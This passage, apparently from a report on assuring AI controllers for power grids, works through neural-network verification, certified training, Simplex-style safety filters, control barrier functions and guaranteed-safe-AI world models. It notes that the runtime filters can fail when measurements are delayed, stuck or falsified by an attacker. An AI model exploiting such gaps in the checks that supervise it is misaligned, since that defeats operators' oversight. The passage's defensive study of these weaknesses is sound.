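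Anomaly detection looks less promising for emergencies as fast as these. One standard method compares the latest k measurements with the k before them and reports a change if they differ. With k = 12 and a reading every five seconds, collecting the latest batch takes a minute. Most of Iberia's collapse took place in 78 seconds. A detector might have given earlier warning, since voltages had been unusually variable all morning, but by 12:32 the swings had stopped and the voltage was back below 420 kilovolts. If a controller had abstained and handed over the grid when the voltage began rising rapidly, human operators would have had about a minute to act. People were already too slow that day. About 42% of the capacity of Spain's shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power, was still unconnected at 12:32 because staff had to switch them in by hand.

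A portfolio of defences would have helped if they had responded to different conditions. Automatic load shedding in Spain and Portugal worked as designed, but its designers had prepared for a shortage of power and falling frequency. Disconnecting customers also reduces the load on lines, which tends to raise voltage. The panel now recommends defences that respond to fast changes in voltage, and automatic switching for the reactors.

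Robust optimisation can help with unforeseen conditions, even though Dietterich lists it under known unknowns, because the planner doesn't need to know why something might go wrong if the set U describes the effect. A grid that can survive the sudden loss of 1,200 megawatts will survive it whether the cause is a fire, a turbine setting or a software error. California's near miss was an example. According to Power Magazine, the panel's simulations showed that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade in Iberia. Operators would not have needed to foresee the exact sequence of trips.

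Such a reserve has to protect against the right problem. Rising voltage caused the blackout, so a planner could have spent heavily on robustness to falling frequency and still lost the grid. Some commentators blamed a shortage of inertia, the rotational energy that slows a fall in frequency. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout*, from the British energy research centre UKERC, quotes the panel's finding that even much higher inertia would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronised with the rest of Europe.

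## Mathematical proofs about neural networks

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a system meets a specification for every case in a defined set, including the cases nobody tried.

### Infinitely many inputs at once

In his interview with Wiblin and Harris, Kohli said that checking even a small image network one input at a time would use up all the computation in the universe. His team instead described the inputs by their boundaries, just as six equations, for the four walls, the floor and the ceiling, can describe a room that contains infinitely many points.

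The verifier (the program that looks for a proof) first describes the set of inputs by a few bounds. It then works out, layer by layer, what range of values each part of the network can produce. Finally, it compares the range of the output with the specification. Most layers of a neural network add up weighted inputs and apply a simple function to each sum, often ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

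Take a network with two inputs, x1 between 0.9 and 1.1 and x2 between -0.1 and 0.1, and the output

y = ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2)

Suppose the specification requires y to stay between -0.3 and 0.3. The sum x1 + x2 lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and so does the difference x1 − x2. Both are positive, so ReLU changes neither. Subtracting one range from the other gives

0.8 − 1.2 ≤ y ≤ 1.2 − 0.8

or -0.4 to 0.4, which is too wide to prove the property. But the property is true. Since both ReLUs leave their inputs alone, y is simply 2 × x2, and its real range is -0.2 to 0.2. The calculation went wrong because it treated the two terms as unrelated. To reach 0.4, x1 would have to be 1.1 in one term and 0.9 in the other.

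This method, interval bound propagation, computes a range that always contains every real output, so it never passes a network that breaks the specification. However, the range can be wider than the real outputs, so the method may fail to prove a true property. The excess width tends to grow with every layer, and in a deep network the final range can be too wide to be useful.

### Tighter bounds and their price

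A better method tracks how each quantity depends on the inputs. The verifier stores the formula x1 + x2 instead of the range 0.8 to 1.2. The x1 terms then cancel, and the example gives exactly -0.2 to 0.2.

ReLU makes this harder when its input can have either sign, because its graph then has a bend. Widen the range of x1 to between -0.9 and 0.9, and call the two sums z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2. Both now lie between -1 and 1. A linear relaxation encloses the bent graph between two straight lines. The upper line is (z + 1)/2, and the lower line can be s × z for any slope s from 0 to 1. With a slope of one half, the output satisfies

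y ≤ (z1 + 1)/2 − z2/2 = x2 + 1/2 ≤ 0.6

The same argument in the other direction gives y ≥ -0.6. These bounds are tighter than the -1 to 1 that intervals alone would give, but still not tight enough to prove the property. They depend on the slope s, and with s = 0 the upper bound would be 1. Leading verifiers therefore adjust the slopes automatically to get the tightest bound.

Branch-and-bound removes the remaining error by splitting the problem into two cases at a ReLU's bend. If z1 is negative, its ReLU gives zero, so y cannot be above zero. If z1 is positive, then y = z1 − ReLU(z2). Since ReLU(z2) is never less than z2, y is at most z1 − z2 = 2 × x2, which is at most 0.2. So y ≤ 0.2 in both cases. Splitting on z2 gives y ≥ -0.2 in the same way, which completes the proof of the property.

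Here each bound needed one split. A network with 50 such bends could need up to 2^50 cases, about a million billion, although a good verifier settles most of them in large groups. A verifier can also run specific inputs through the network. *E-Globe* (2026) explains that the true worst case is at least as bad as the result for any input tested this way, and no worse than the bound from the relaxation. Branching narrows the gap between these two limits.

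No known method avoids the explosion of cases in every network. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues showed that exact verification is NP-complete even when ReLU is the only nonlinear function in the network. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem can be checked quickly, but no known method always finds one quickly. Such a method would also make many other hard problems quick to solve.

A logic puzzle written as a network, with 1 for true and 0 for false, shows why. If a clause of the puzzle requires at least one of a, b and c to be true, the expression 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c) equals 1 when the clause is satisfied and 0 when it is not. A network can add up these values for many clauses, and a second output can rule out inputs other than 0 and 1. Anyone who can decide whether the total ever reaches the number of clauses can therefore decide whether the puzzle has a solution.

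NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases, and many practical ones are easier. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 100 of these puzzles with up to 100 variables, which allow up to 2^100 combinations. Four of the 13 competing programs solved all 100 puzzles. The ACAS Xu benchmark consists of small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its 186 questions originally took between seconds and days each, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three programs settled all 186 with a limit of about two minutes per question.

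### Training a network so that a proof is possible

Developers can also make the network easier to verify. In certified training, the training program calculates bounds on the network's worst behaviour over a whole set of inputs, then adjusts the weights both to improve those bounds and to reduce ordinary errors. This works because the bounds are functions of the weights. The trained network behaves better in the worst case, or at least its good behaviour is easier to prove.

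The usual price is accuracy. Ladner and colleagues give figures for networks that sort the small photographs of a standard collection, CIFAR-10, into ten categories. Certified accuracy counts a photograph only if the network classifies it correctly and a verifier proves that no small change to its pixels would alter the answer:

| Largest change to each pixel value | Accuracy | Certified accuracy |
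|---|---|---|
| 2/255 of the full range | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| 8/255 of the full range | 57.2% | 35.5% |

Networks with ordinary training have classified well over 90% of these photographs correctly for years. Protection against a change of about 3% in each pixel value therefore reduces the number of correct answers by more than a third.

A wider version of the first network was slightly more accurate, at 85.4%, but its certified accuracy was only 60.3%. For 14.3% of the photographs, the verifier had not reached a result after 1,000 seconds. The network's classifications of some of those photographs may well be robust, so a faster verifier could raise the certified accuracy without any change to the network.

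### Proofs about optimal power flow

Optimal power flow calculates the cheapest generator settings that meet demand within the limits on voltage, lines and generators. The calculation is slow on a large grid, so researchers train neural networks to imitate its answers. In 2020, Andreas Venzke, Spyros Chatzivasileiadis and colleagues worked out worst-case guarantees for such networks. They rewrote the network as an optimisation problem in which each ReLU neuron has an on-off switch, and searched for the demand that would break a limit by the most. This gives an exact answer, but every extra neuron can add another switch, which makes the problem harder to solve, and the equations of alternating current make it harder still.

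Chatzivasileiadis's group has since moved to the faster bounds described above. In *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025) trained networks for simulated grids with 57 to 793 buses. Each network had three hidden layers of 75 to 250 neurons. The proofs covered every combination of loads with each load between 60% and 100% of its nominal value, and the largest grid had 503 loads.

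A verifier only checks whether a violation can exceed a given size, so they narrowed down the size by repeated halving. If the verifier ran out of time, they kept the last bound it had proved, so a bound could be loose but not wrong. They allowed 100 seconds for the two smaller grids and 300 for the larger ones.

The table shows how far outside its permitted range a voltage could go, as a percentage of normal voltage, for networks that predict the voltage at every bus. The test results are for the networks with certified training:

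| Grid | Worst in 5,000 tests | Proved bound, certified training | Proved bound, ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 buses | 0% | 13% | 344% |
| 118 buses | 2% | 38% | 132% |
| 300 buses | 8% | 37% | 273% |
| 793 buses | 5% | 35% | 5,300% |

Certified training made the bounds much tighter, but they are still too loose to rely on when running a grid. If the lowest permitted voltage at a bus is 94% of normal, a bound of 35% allows the voltage to fall to 59%. In 2003 the Sammis–Star line tripped with its voltage still above 90%. The true worst case for the 793-bus network is unknown, but it lies between the 5% found in tests and the 35% that the proof allows.

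Giraud and colleagues describe their work as the first complete verification of all operating limits for networks of this scale, meaning that they proved a bound on every kind of violation. Most of those bounds are above zero, so they do not rule out violations, but some of the proofs do. The network for 57 buses cannot overload a line at any load in the range, if the grid model is right. In a second design, which predicts only generator settings, the network for 118 buses cannot set a generator's voltage outside its limits.

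The loosest bounds concern generator output. With ordinary training, the bound for the 793-bus grid was 3,820 units. At the usual 100 megawatts per unit, that is 382,000 megawatts, about 29 times the grid's total nominal load. Certified training reduced the bound to 4.66 units, or 466 megawatts.

One difficulty is that the program must calculate currents from the predicted voltages. A line with very little impedance carries a large current for a tiny difference in voltage, so an error of 1% of normal voltage at one end can cause an error of 50 units of current and make the calculated power very uncertain.

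Certified training had smaller drawbacks here than it did with photographs. On the 793-bus grid, the network's generation costs were slightly closer to the optimum than those of the ordinarily trained network, and on the 300-bus grid they were about two percentage points further away. Certified training took 12 to 42% longer for the networks that predict every voltage. However, on the largest grid it worsened the match between supply and demand at individual buses, which an operator who looked only at total cost would not notice. The match fell from 89.5% to 84.9% for ordinary (active) power and from 81.7% to 72.0% for reactive power.

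The 2026 competition also had a benchmark on optimal power flow. Its 69 properties covered power balance, line limits, generator limits and voltage, but only for small changes around a demand pattern with a known safe solution. The winning program, α,β-CROWN, proved 62 of the properties and found counterexamples to six, leaving one undecided. The designers had chosen the size of the disturbances and the permitted violations so that a simple search would not find a failure. Such a search would therefore have missed real failures in at least six cases.

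Other work extends the proofs to new kinds of network. *Reachability-Based Formal Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Node and Edge Features* (2026) covers networks built on a map of the grid, and allows for errors in line properties as well as bus measurements. To certify a network that predicts the effects of equipment failures, *AC Power Flow Contingency Analysis Using a Single Deep Neural Network* (2026) calculates how steeply the network's output can change.

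### How large a network can be

The competition gives a fair picture of what verifiers can handle, because the organisers run every program on hardware of equal cost. The table shows how many questions α,β-CROWN settled, either with a proof or with a counterexample:

| Type of network | Parameters | Settled |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision advice | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Optimal power flow | 4,000 to 680,000 | 68 of 69 |
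| Image classification, small transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 |
| Image classification, CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| Image classification, VGG-16 | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

Difficulty depends on more than size. The verifier settled every question about VGG-16, the largest network, but left more than a third of those about the transformers unsettled, even though the transformers have about 2,000 times fewer parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The comparison is not quite fair, because some of the VGG-16 questions let only a single pixel change, while the designers of the transformer benchmark removed the questions that a basic method could already prove. But transformers also multiply quantities that each depend on the input, and such products are hard to bound tightly.

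Today's most capable language models are transformers too. Developers rarely publish the size of these models, but Kimi K2, an openly released model from 2025, has about a trillion parameters. That is roughly 7,000 times as many as VGG-16 and more than 13 million times as many as the competition's transformers. Nobody is close to proving anything comparable about a model of that size. But a network that imitates optimal power flow needs only a few hundred neurons, so the method is much better suited to narrow components of a grid's software than to a general-purpose AI system.

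A proof is also only as reliable as the program that produces it. Another competitor, ACT, reported proofs of all 200 properties of the transformers. These may be correct, but the benchmark's designers had removed most of the questions with known counterexamples, so a faulty verifier could score well without anyone noticing. ACT also gave ten incorrect answers elsewhere. The winner gave one incorrect answer in the whole regular track. The runner-up, Vibecheck, gave none, although its developers had an AI coding tool write it in two months.

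Even a correct verifier usually assumes exact arithmetic, while the network runs on a computer that rounds numbers. The difference can matter when an output is very close to its limit. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check. The checker would be ordinary software and much simpler than the verifier, so engineers could more easily show that it is correct.

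### Whether the right thing was proved

The main objection to these proofs is that most of them cover too little. A proof that tiny changes to one photograph will not alter a classifier's answer gives no assurance about any other photograph. Robustness to tiny changes is also a poor substitute for what people want, which is a classifier that recognises a school bus in any image that shows one. No one can write an equation for the set of all such images.

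Grids are much better suited to proof because their limits on voltage, current and generator output are numbers, and demand stays within a range that operators know fairly well. Giraud and colleagues could therefore cover a whole range of demand instead of a small neighbourhood around each known case. Kohli similarly said that a limited language is enough to specify what a system should do in a narrow field, but he regarded the choice of language for a general AI system as an open problem.

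This is a good reply, but an exact limit can still be wrong. A neural network proved to keep the Sammis–Star line within FirstEnergy's rating could still have loaded it well above the lower rating that the company's neighbours used.

The proofs also assume a particular grid. The power-flow models that Dogoulis and colleagues tested performed poorly when a line was missing, and in most comparisons the error was larger when the line had been attached to a well-connected bus. Nobody had formally verified those models, but a proof for the intact grid would not have covered the missing line. To satisfy the N-1 criterion on a grid with 1,000 lines, engineers would have to repeat the proof for 1,000 grids, each missing a different line. At 300 seconds each, this would take one computer about three and a half days for a single limit. That is practical if the neural network rarely changes, but much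 less so if its owner retrains it every week. A proof about how the grid responds over time after losing a line would also need a model of that response.

Engineers can enforce some limits without a proof about the network, for example by replacing any generator setting above the maximum with the maximum. They can't set voltages and line flows directly, because these follow from the physics of the whole grid. An operator can instead check them by running a conventional power-flow calculation on each of the network's answers before using it. The design that predicts only generator settings already needs this calculation, which limits it to 40 to 140 times the speed of a conventional solver. The design that predicts every voltage skips the calculation and is 6,780 to 60,397 times as fast as the solver. An operator who can accept the lower speed may get more protection from checking each answer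 than from a proof that allows voltages to miss their limits by 35%.

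## Safety filters and backup controllers

A safety filter checks every action a neural network proposes while the system runs, and changes or blocks any that could lead to an unsafe state. An operator who checks each of the network's answers before using it already has a simple safety filter. Because every command must pass the filter before reaching the equipment, engineers can verify the filter, which is a simpler program, and don't have to prove anything about the network. But when the filter blocks a command, something else has to run the equipment, and such a backup is unusually hard to design for a power grid.

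### A simple program that guards a complicated one

The computer scientist Lui Sha described the idea in his 2001 article "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". According to a dissertation from Sha's group (Crenshaw, 2008), his Simplex architecture combines two algorithms so that a system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the use of a backup with a sorting program. Suppose engineers can prove that a slow program sorts correctly but cannot prove it for a fast, complicated one. They give the fast program a deadline and let it reorder the list, but not add, remove or alter items. They can then check that the list is in order with a single pass. If the fast program misses the deadline or leaves the list out of order, the slow program sorts it instead, so the result is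 always correct, however bad the fast program is.

Control is harder, because there may be no way to tell whether a single command is correct. Sha's solution is to check whether the backup controller could still recover from the state the command would lead to. If it could, the command goes through, even if it is a poor one. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions the secondary one can handle.

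The backup can be much less capable than the controller it replaces, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) notes for learned controllers. A grid's backup could waste fuel and still be a good backup. But Sha requires engineers to verify that faults in the complicated software cannot corrupt the simple software, that the simple software runs on time, and that it works despite every fault they have planned for. FirstEnergy's backup server in 2003 would have failed the requirement on corruption, because it took over the stalled alarm program along with everything else.

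In the traditional design, the backup keeps control permanently once it takes over. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) added a way to return control to a neural network and to retrain it after an unsafe command. Without a way to return control, a single false alarm would deprive a utility of the benefits of its AI controller until an engineer intervened.

### Shields for systems that learn

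In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error, and some of the errors may be dangerous. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) proposed a filter, called a shield, that works during training as well as afterwards.

To build a shield, engineers write down what must never happen and make a rough model of the environment. A program then treats the two as a game in which the environment moves and the controller replies. It finds every state from which the environment could force a violation, and the shield forbids any action that leads to such a state. A car heading for a cliff, for example, has to brake long before it reaches the edge. The shield can either give the learner a list of safe actions to choose from or replace the learner's choice only when it is unsafe.

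This suits a controller that opens and closes circuit breakers, because such a controller chooses among discrete actions. The rule could be the N-1 criterion, with the model assuming that any one line could trip after each action. The model of the environment can be coarse, but it must include everything the real environment might do.

Blocking unsafe actions does not always reduce a learner's performance. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) reports that, in simulated navigation tasks, learners with a valid filter committed no safety violations and earned rewards at least as high as those of standard methods. A filter that relied on a learned estimate of danger made violations much rarer but did not eliminate them. These tasks were far simpler than running a power grid, so the results do not show that a filter would preserve performance there.

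### How fast frequency may fall

Frequency and voltage change continuously, so engineers often use a control barrier function instead. This is a measure h of the distance from a limit, positive when the system is safe and zero at the limit. The filter enforces

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive number that the designer chooses. The system may approach the limit quickly while it is far away, but it has to slow down as it gets closer.

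Suppose a 50 Hz grid, simplified to a single bus, has an inertia constant of 4 seconds. Its frequency is 49.6 Hz and must not fall below 49.2 Hz, so h is 0.4 Hz. With α = 0.5 per second, the frequency may fall by at most 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 Hz per second. By the swing equation, a power shortage ΔP, expressed as a fraction of the grid's power, makes the frequency fall by 50 × ΔP / (2 × 4) = 6.25 × ΔP Hz per second. The largest permitted shortage is therefore 0.2 / 6.25 = 0.032, or 3.2% of the grid's power, and the filter blocks any command that would cause a larger one.

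| Frequency | Distance h | Fastest permitted fall | Largest permitted shortage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50.0 Hz | 0.8 Hz | 0.40 Hz per second | 6.4% |
| 49.6 Hz | 0.4 Hz | 0.20 Hz per second | 3.2% |
| 49.3 Hz | 0.1 Hz | 0.05 Hz per second | 0.8% |
| 49.2 Hz | 0 | 0 | 0% |

If the controller always used the whole allowance, h would shrink as 0.4 × e^(−0.5t). The frequency would be about 49.35 Hz after two seconds and 49.203 Hz after ten, but it would never reach 49.2 Hz.

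The filter does not have to reject a command outright. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, combined barrier functions with a fast optimisation that runs while the system operates. In a filter, this optimisation finds the safe command u closest to the proposed command u0:

minimise (u − u0)² subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh

If the grid frequency is 49.6 Hz and an AI controller requests enough battery charging to leave the grid 5% short of power, the filter reduces the charging until the shortage is 3.2%.

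A larger α gives the AI more freedom but requires faster equipment. With α = 2 per second, the filter would permit a shortage of 12.8% at 49.6 Hz, but a controller that used the whole allowance would have to reduce the shortage to 1.7% within a second.

A filter can block commands but can't stop a generator from breaking down. If the grid is at 49.6 Hz and suddenly loses 10% of its power, the filter has to add at least 6.8% immediately, perhaps from batteries. If the batteries can supply only 5%, the frequency will reach the limit in about 1.3 seconds unless something else responds. The mathematical guarantee holds only while the filter controls enough power to meet the condition.

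### Evidence from fighter aircraft

The best field evidence comes from aviation, where the unverified controller is a human pilot. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) compares a fighter's predicted path with a map of the terrain. It takes over if the aircraft is about to hit the ground and the pilot does not react, perhaps because high acceleration has made them faint. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes the backup controller as a preset manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up.

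The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* puts the total at 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Both organisations helped develop the system, and counting a save means judging that the pilot would not have recovered alone. Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024) attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground. The laboratory claims that the system can prevent 98% of these crashes in F-16s.

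Air Combat Command says one of the design rules is that the system should activate only when it has to. Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose and would soon distrust a system that kept taking the controls. Other forces are now adopting the system. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports its planned installation on two types of American naval aircraft, and NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports that Israel will fit it to its F-16s.

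A safety filter is of little use against a fault that also disables the filter. On 6 January 2026, a Taiwanese F-16V disappeared over the sea after its pilot reported a fault in the mission computer. The fault kept him from seeing his flight path or determining his altitude, according to FlightGlobal's *Taiwan urges faster Auto-GCAS installation after F-16V disappears*. The aircraft did not have the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which is such a filter. In NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026), a former F-16 instructor warns against the common assumption that Auto GCAS would have saved the pilot, because it takes its data from the mission computer and cannot act if that computer fails.

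### Tests on simulated grids

No comparable record exists for AI controllers on power grids, so the evidence comes from simulation. Albustami, Taha and Johnson (2026), in *Power System CBFs*, put a barrier filter around the conventional controllers of two standard test grids, one with four generators and one with ten generators and 39 buses. They kept the equations for power flow across the network, which many earlier filters had simplified away, so their filter could protect voltage as well as frequency. The table converts their safety margins into the largest deviation from normal:

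| Grid and disturbance | Limit | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 generators, load rises 5% | 5% of voltage | 9.5% | 3.4% |
| 4 generators, one trips | 0.5 Hz | 0.66 Hz | 0.62 Hz |
| 10 generators, load rises 15% | 5% of voltage | 16% | 8% |
| 10 generators, load rises 20% | 5% of voltage | Voltage collapse | 9% |

The filter kept the grid within its limits in only one of these four cases. In the other three, the adjustments it was allowed to make to the generators' settings were too small, although preventing a collapse is still a considerable benefit. When a generator tripped on the larger grid, the ordinary controls were sufficient and the filter correctly did nothing.

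Learned controllers have had less demanding tests. In *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022) used a neural network to run a simulated microgrid, a small local grid, with a verified conventional controller as backup. The microgrid stayed safe even when they attacked the neural network, and they found that the switching rules were not overly cautious. On larger grids, Albustami and colleagues note that earlier researchers combined reinforcement learning with barriers or similar safeguards. But some of these safeguards were themselves learned from data, and others depended on simplified grid models.

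Another approach is to train a controller to avoid violations, without a filter that enforces the limits. *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* (2026) describes a controller that switches a grid's connections and was trained partly on examples improved by a language model. Depending on the month, the rate of voltage violations was 1.5% to 4.3% without intervention and below 0.5% with the controller. This is a useful improvement, but a comparison with doing nothing doesn't show how much of it came from the safety measures. A rate below 0.5% can also still include some violations, which a working filter is supposed to prevent.

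### A grid has no safe stop

After Auto GCAS pulls a fighter up, the aircraft can level off and give the pilot time to recover. A factory robot can stop. A power grid has no equivalent safe state, because switching it off is the failure the filter is supposed to prevent. Its backup controller has to keep power flowing during the emergency that triggered the filter.

Conventional control is the obvious candidate for the backup controller. Governors, voltage regulators and fixed operating rules have been used for decades, much like the control laws of the 747. But a handover could happen at any moment, so the AI must always keep the grid in a state that conventional control can manage. Suppose conventional control can cope with a sudden failure only if lines are loaded to no more than 80% of their ratings, while the AI could cope at 95%. The filter must hold the AI to 80%. The utility still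 gains from cheaper or faster decisions below that level, but it can't use the extra capacity. If it retires the generators that conventional control relies on, the range of safe operating states shrinks further.

Controlled load shedding works quickly and needs little forecasting. In the worked example, disconnecting 6.8% of demand after the sudden loss of 10% of supply would satisfy the barrier condition, and disconnecting 10% would stop the fall in frequency. The amount needed depends on when the load is disconnected. In 2003, automatic shedding in Cleveland disconnected more load than would have been enough a few minutes earlier, but it still failed. Shedding also has to address the right problem, which in Spain and Portugal was voltage, not frequency.

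Operators can also split a failing grid into islands to keep the failure from spreading. An island survives only if its supply and demand roughly match, as they happened to in New England in 2003. If an area uses 1,300 megawatts and generates 1,000, it must shed 23% of its load as soon as it separates. Engineers can choose the boundaries in advance, but power flows change from hour to hour, so boundaries that work at night may fail on a hot afternoon.

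Designers can reply that a backup only has to be much less harmful than a blackout. A grid could fall back first to conventional control, then to limited load shedding, and finally to separation into islands. This seems the right answer, but it makes the backup more complicated and therefore harder to verify. Someone also has to decide in advance whose power goes off first. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, a plan for a British research programme, proposes certifying a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller together. It mentions balancing the grid as a possible application but does not specify what a grid's backup would do.

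### Who verifies the backup

Sha's design requires engineers to verify the backup controller in advance, but *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) showed that checks during operation can replace this verification. Before accepting a new command, the system checks that a sequence of backup commands could still keep it safe afterwards. If the check fails, the system follows the last sequence that passed. In simulations, groups of F-16s controlled by neural networks avoided colliding even though the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands.

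This lets engineers use a sophisticated backup that nobody could verify in advance, which is attractive for a grid. However, the check needs a model that predicts what each sequence would do, and it must finish in time. In the hardest test by Albustami and colleagues, their filter averaged 15 milliseconds per step but took 87 on the slowest step, with only 20 available. A filter that is usually fast enough may be late in an emergency, when the calculations are hardest.

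Proving safety in advance also has drawbacks. Albustami and colleagues proved that frequency on the 39-bus grid would stay within its limits for 2.5 seconds while load rose by 2%, allowing for a 1% error in the forecast. The proof took about eight minutes and did not cover the severe disturbances that made the filter useful, because the filter could not guarantee that frequency would stay within its limits in those cases. They also had to derive the filter's equations once for each grid, which took minutes for 39 buses but did not finish in a practical time for 140. They suggest dividing a large grid into parts or supervising only the quantities that are easier to calculate.

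A utility would probably rely on others to build the safety filter and prove that it works. If the AI's supplier does both, one misunderstanding about the grid could affect the AI, the filter and the proof. Using separate teams would help, unless they started from the same faulty grid model.

### Late and false measurements

The barrier condition depends on the present frequency, but a filter uses a measurement that may be out of date. Suppose frequency is falling at 0.625 Hz per second and the measurement is half a second old. When the measurement is 49.6 Hz, the true frequency is about 49.29 Hz. The filter then permits a shortage of 3.2%, although only 0.7% is safe.

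A safety filter may also need an estimate of how fast frequency is changing. *Multi-time-scale Control of Power Systems* (2026) warns that calculating this rate directly from the measured frequency can amplify noise. Smoothing the signal reduces the noise but adds delay, so engineers have to design the measuring equipment and the safety filter together.

False measurements can be worse, because they can mislead both the AI and the filter. A meter stuck at 50 Hz would make the filter allow a shortage of 6.4% whatever the actual frequency. A reading that is too low could make the filter shed load for no reason, much as the solar inverters shut down during the Blue Cut fire.

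Designers usually handle measurement error by adding a safety margin. If the measured frequency may be wrong by up to 0.05 Hz, the designer can set the limit at 49.25 Hz instead of 49.2 Hz. At a reading of 49.6 Hz, the filter then permits a shortage of 2.8% instead of 3.2%, a modest reduction. A margin works for errors of a known size but not against an attacker who can send the filter any reading. To guard against such an attacker, the filter needs its own meters, preferably of a different kind, and a way to compare their readings with those of other meters nearby.

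### Many filters at once

A large grid would need many filters, and they could overreact together. Suppose the grid suddenly loses 10% of its supply, and two filters each add 6.8% before either can observe the other's response. The grid then has a 3.6% surplus, and its frequency rises at 0.225 Hz per second. If both filters withdraw their power at the same time, the frequency falls again.

In *Decentralized Control Barrier Function Filters for Frequency Containment With Inverters*, Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese (2026) designed local filters to work together. They started from an ideal filter that knows the state of the whole network, then derived a small program for each inverter that approximates it using only the local frequency and its rate of change. They tested the design in a detailed simulation of a 60 Hz grid with 39 buses, five generators and five inverters by suddenly adding 525 megawatts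 of demand. The filters kept the frequency at every inverter from falling more than 0.07 Hz below normal, the limit set for the test, which several inverters exceeded without them. The result was the same with seven inverters and three generators.

The filters failed when the researchers limited the inverters' power. Two inverters reached their maximum output, and the frequency at one of them fell below the limit. There were no violations when the filters responded within about 0.012 seconds, less than one cycle of the current, but violations appeared and grew as the filters became slower. Violations appeared sooner in the detailed simulation than in the simplified model used for the design, so testing only on the simplified model would have given too optimistic a result. The researchers leave delays in measurement and power delivery to future work.

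These filters also share a design and a goal, but on a real grid, one manufacturer's filters might protect frequency while another's protect voltage, and an action that helps frequency can harm voltage, or the reverse. Each filter could meet its own specification while the combination caused a blackout, much as the relays did in 2003. A central filter could avoid some of these conflicts. *Multi-time-scale Control of Power Systems* suggests placing one over automatic generation control, the program that regularly adjusts generators across a region, to keep the program's commands from overloading a line. This filter would have data from the whole region, but it would depend on communication links, and a fault in it could affect every generator it supervises.

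## Guarantees that rest on a model of the world

A proof about a neural network covers the network's outputs, and a safety filter checks one command at a time. Whether a city still has power tomorrow also depends on the weather and on how the grid and several million customers respond to those commands. Guaranteeing the city's power supply therefore requires a mathematical model of all of them.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) introduced the name "guaranteed safe AI" for a family of methods that attempt this. Its 17 authors, who include Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, want developers of risky AI systems to have to show that their systems are safe, as builders of aircraft and nuclear plants do, and they doubt that testing alone can show it. They compare AI with bridges, about a quarter of which collapsed within the decade when built in the 1870s, whereas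 fewer than 0.4% now fail per decade. They credit the improvement to better theory, though better steel and regular inspections must have helped too.

### The three parts of the guarantee

A guaranteed safe AI system comes with a number, such as an upper limit on the chance of a blackout within a year, and evidence for it that outsiders can check. Three components produce the number and the evidence. The world model is a mathematical description of how the environment responds to the system's actions. The safety specification states exactly which results are acceptable. The verifier shows that the AI meets the specification within the world model.

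Dalrymple and colleagues add two conditions. The specification should reflect levels of risk that society has accepted, ideally after public deliberation. The world model should include every future effect that matters to the specification and should overstate the range of possible effects where it can't be exact.

An engineer can prove that a neural network follows some rules, such as never setting a generator above its maximum output, by examining the network alone. A rule against voltage collapse in Cleveland concerns the outcome of the network's commands, so the proof also requires a model of how the grid responds to them.

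Dalrymple and colleagues expect that in many cases a world model will be easier to build than an understanding of the AI itself that is good enough to trust it. They give the example of chess, whose rules are much simpler than a program that plays it well. Similarly, the power-flow equations fit on a page, while a learned controller may have millions of weights.

The world model has to express two kinds of ignorance. Bayesian uncertainty comes with a probability, such as a 1% chance that a certain generator fails in the next hour. Knightian uncertainty, which takes its name from the economist Frank Knight, comes without one. For example, a wind forecast may be up to 300 megawatts too high, and nobody may know how likely each error is. The verifier then needs a limit δ that holds for every value u in the range U:

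maximum over u in U of P(harm given u) ≤ δ

Suppose the generator supplies 600 megawatts and the operator holds 800 megawatts in reserve. If the wind forecast is right, the reserve covers the loss of the generator. If the forecast is 300 megawatts too high, losing the generator leaves the grid 100 megawatts short. The operator can therefore guarantee only that the chance of a shortage is at most 1%, however unlikely the bad forecast is. With 900 megawatts in reserve, the chance falls to zero within this model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating people the same way. Since nobody can predict exactly what customers will do, a verifier can instead check every behaviour in a broad set.

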